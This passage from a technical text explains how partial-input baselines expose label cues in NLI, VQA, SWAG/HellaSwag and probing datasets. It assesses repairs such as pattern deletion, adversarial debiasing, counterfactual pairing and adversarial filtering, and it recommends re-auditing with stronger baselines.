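| 4.0 | By pattern | 65.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 |

Training on the two thirds of the data left after deleting by pattern raised accuracy on the hard subset by 2.7 points over training on the full set. The paper gives the subset sizes as 327 and 1,760, and the hard subset must be the smaller one because the patterns are usually right. The gain is therefore about nine examples, while the loss on the easy subset is nearly a hundred. The stricter thresholds mostly cancelled the benefit because they removed so much data.

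Liu and colleagues respond to the warning about "no" by saying that they prefer to delete multi-word patterns such as "There are no". But they also list "no" by itself as a pattern, and its 82.7 percent is above their loosest threshold of 80 percent. A better defence is that, as they describe it, their method deletes every example that contains a pattern, whatever its label, so the word can't become a cue to the other labels. However, the model then gets no training on how to interpret the word.

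The hard subset also tests for the same kind of patterns that guided the deletion. Liu and colleagues don't report a hypothesis-only score for the reduced training sets, so other cues could remain.

### Training against a hypothesis-only classifier

Adversarial debiasing keeps all the data and changes the training instead. Liu and colleagues applied it to InferSent, a model that turns each sentence into a vector and predicts the label from the two vectors. They added a second classifier, the discriminator, which tries to predict the label from the hypothesis vector alone. If L_C is the error of the main classifier and L_D that of the discriminator, then

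- the discriminator learns to minimize L_D;
- the sentence encoders and the main classifier learn to minimize L_C − γL_D.

The encoders therefore learn to make the main classifier right and the discriminator wrong. The number γ sets how much the second aim counts.

The basic version hardly helped, so Liu and colleagues gave examples with strong patterns more weight when training the discriminator, and examples without them more weight when training the main classifier. They also adjusted these weights during training according to the gap in accuracy between easy and hard examples in the development set.

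| InferSent on SNLI | All (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, weighted | 82.2 | 86.9 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial, weights adjusted during training | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 |

The last version narrowed the accuracy gap between easy and hard examples from 38 to 11 points, but 19 of those 27 points came from lower accuracy on easy examples. Liu and colleagues argue that an ideally unbiased model would do about equally well on both subsets, but a model can also close the gap by losing accuracy on correctly labeled examples. On MultiNLI, the same version gained 4 points on hard examples and lost 13 on easy ones.

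A discriminator's failure, like any low partial-input score, doesn't prove that the hypothesis vectors contain no information about the label. Researchers can test this further by freezing the trained encoder and training a new, stronger classifier on the vectors.

### Pairing each item with its opposite

A more expensive repair is to collect, for each item, a near-identical one with a different label. Goyal and colleagues did this for VQA. They showed crowd workers a question, its answer and the 24 photos most similar to the original, and asked them to pick a photo for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photo.

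The answers have to vary for the same question. Making them equally common across the whole dataset wouldn't have been enough, because questions that begin "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98 percent of the time, and a question-only model can use this no matter how many other questions have the answer "no".

The drop in question-only accuracy mentioned earlier, from 48.2 to 43.0 percent, was measured with a balanced training set nearly twice as large as the original. With a balanced set about the same size as the original, accuracy fell to 41.5 percent. Always giving the most common answer also became less accurate, falling from 27.4 to 24.0 percent, so the question-only model's gain over that baseline shrank only from 20.8 points to 17.4, or to 19.0 with the full balanced set.

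One reason is that many questions couldn't be balanced. Workers found no suitable photo for 22 percent of the questions, including some of the easiest to answer without seeing the photo, such as what colour a banana is. In about 9 percent of cases, the new photo had the same answer as the old one.

These figures give a rough upper limit on the question-only score. Of 100 original questions, 78 get a second photo, making 178 items. A question-only model that always made the best guess could get all 22 unpaired items right, one item in each of 71 pairs, and both items in the 7 pairs whose two answers match. That is 107 out of 178, or 60 percent, ignoring the partial credit that VQA gives for less common answers. The pairs alone can't lower the score to that of a model that always answers "yes".

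Pairs also test full-input models better. A model that ignores the photo must give the same answer to both items in a pair. One leading model gave identical answers in 59.9 percent of pairs when trained on the original data and in 49.4 percent when trained on the balanced data. It got both items right in 13.5 percent of pairs with the original data and 17.7 percent with the balanced data.

For NLI, the equivalent is to write new premises for each hypothesis so that it also appears with each of the other labels. This could balance the hypotheses exactly, but the writers' own habits could introduce a cue in the premises. Feng and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which the hypotheses are perfectly balanced but each premise is the name of the label. Researchers should therefore rerun the baseline for every part of the input, not just the part that leaked.

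### Choosing wrong answers that fool a classifier

Dataset builders can also use partial-input classifiers while they are making the data. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced a method called adversarial filtering for a dataset of 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives the start of a video caption, and the right ending usually comes from the real caption. A small language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each context. The filtering then repeated these steps:

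1. Split the questions at random into two parts.
2. Train classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other part, replace wrong endings that the classifiers recognize with candidates that they find harder to reject.

The classifiers used stylistic features such as length, common words and how predictable the text was. Their accuracy fell from about 60 percent to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings, and the whole dataset cost $23,000.

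The paper's own tests already showed that the endings contained cues to the correct answer. A simple word-based classifier that saw only the endings scored 27 to 29 percent, close to the 25 percent expected by chance, but a stronger one using pretrained word representations scored about 43 percent. The best model at the time that saw the full input scored 59 percent, and people scored 88 percent. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle artifacts probably remained.

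BERT soon reached 86.7 percent on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that it still scored 74.8 percent when trained on the endings alone, and 60.4 percent when the words of those endings were also shuffled. The endings alone gave BERT about four fifths of its gain over guessing. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG as a dataset that partial-input baselines could not solve but a stronger full-input model could. A stronger partial-input baseline would have shown that much of SWAG could be solved from the endings.

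Filtering could not have fixed this, because it can only choose among the endings the language model wrote. If all of those endings differ from human writing in a way that BERT can detect but the filter's classifiers can't, no selection will remove the difference. The 2019 study tested this by repeating the filtering with BERT as the classifier. With SWAG's generated endings, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75 percent. With endings from GPT, a better language model, it fell below 30 percent.

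HellaSwag used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to filter them. Given the full input, BERT scored only 47.3 percent on the resulting dataset, while people scored 95.6 percent. Yet the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B described earlier gets 87 percent right from the endings alone. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had a language model look for flaws in the validation set. It found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings of 68.6 percent of questions, but in the right ending of only 24.1 percent. One wrong ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". BERT often failed to reject these endings in 2019, but newer models can recognize many of them as bad writing.

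Removing the answer options can also repair a multiple-choice test. Chandak and colleagues have models answer in their own words, then use another language model to compare each answer with the correct one. This makes choices-only shortcuts impossible, but many questions don't work without their options. A first filter kept about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions. When people checked 800 of these, they judged only 493 to be specific enough and to have a single answer. Law, psychology and history shrank the most.

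### Repairing probing data

Probing datasets often consist of short statements that researchers write or generate, so they can match the wording across labels from the start. Suppose the property is truth and the statements say which country a city is in. The researcher writes a true statement for each city, then makes the false ones by shuffling the countries so that no city keeps its own. Each city and each country then occurs equally often in true and false statements, so counting single words doesn't help predict the label. Adding a negated version of every statement makes "not" equally common in true and false statements too, since "Kraków is not in Spain" is true and "Kraków is not in Poland" is false.

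Combinations of words can still reveal the label, as with relational cues in NLI. A classifier could memorize that "Kraków" and "Poland" go together in true statements. To prevent this, the researcher can split the data by city as well as by template, so that the test set contains only new cities and new templates.

Matching is harder when the label depends on the model's behavior. A researcher can't know in advance which questions the model will get wrong, but can record which ones it gets right and wrong, then keep equal numbers of both within each topic.

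For a lying probe, the researcher could pair each instruction, to lie or to be honest, with equal numbers of true and false answers. The instruction would then not predict whether the answer is false. However, a false answer from a model that was trying to be honest is a mistake, not a lie, so a probe trained on these true/false labels would detect false answers in general.

Deleting the items that a text-only baseline solves has the same drawbacks here as in NLI, and it biased the comparison of encoders on the edge-probing data.

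A second dataset with different wording is a good check on all these repairs. The researcher trains the probe and the text-only baseline on the first dataset, then tests both on the second to see whether the probe still works when the baseline doesn't. Garg did this with number comparisons and translations. The second dataset shouldn't come from the same templates or language model as the first, or it may contain the same cue.

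### The re-audit

After any repair, researchers should retrain the partial-input baseline from scratch on the repaired data. The old baseline has learned the cues that the repair removed, so its score is bound to fall. In the example with "no", it would label all 173 remaining hypotheses contradictions and get every one wrong, while a retrained baseline would learn to answer "neutral" and get 58 percent right.

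The new baseline should also be stronger than the classifier that guided the repair. SWAG looked clean when tested with the classifiers that had filtered it, but not when tested with BERT. GoldenSwag looked cleaner than HellaSwag when researchers only prompted models, but not after they fine-tuned one. After two researchers showed that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer in TruthfulQA, its creators released a version with only one wrong option per question. Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier still got 83 percent right without seeing the questions.

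The report should give the stronger classifier's score on both the original and the repaired data, each with its own majority baseline. If the repair made the dataset smaller, the classifier for the original data should train on a random sample the size of the repaired dataset, since less training data can lower the score by itself. The report should also state how many items the repair removed and which kinds it removed most often, because the repaired dataset may no longer cover the task it was built to test.
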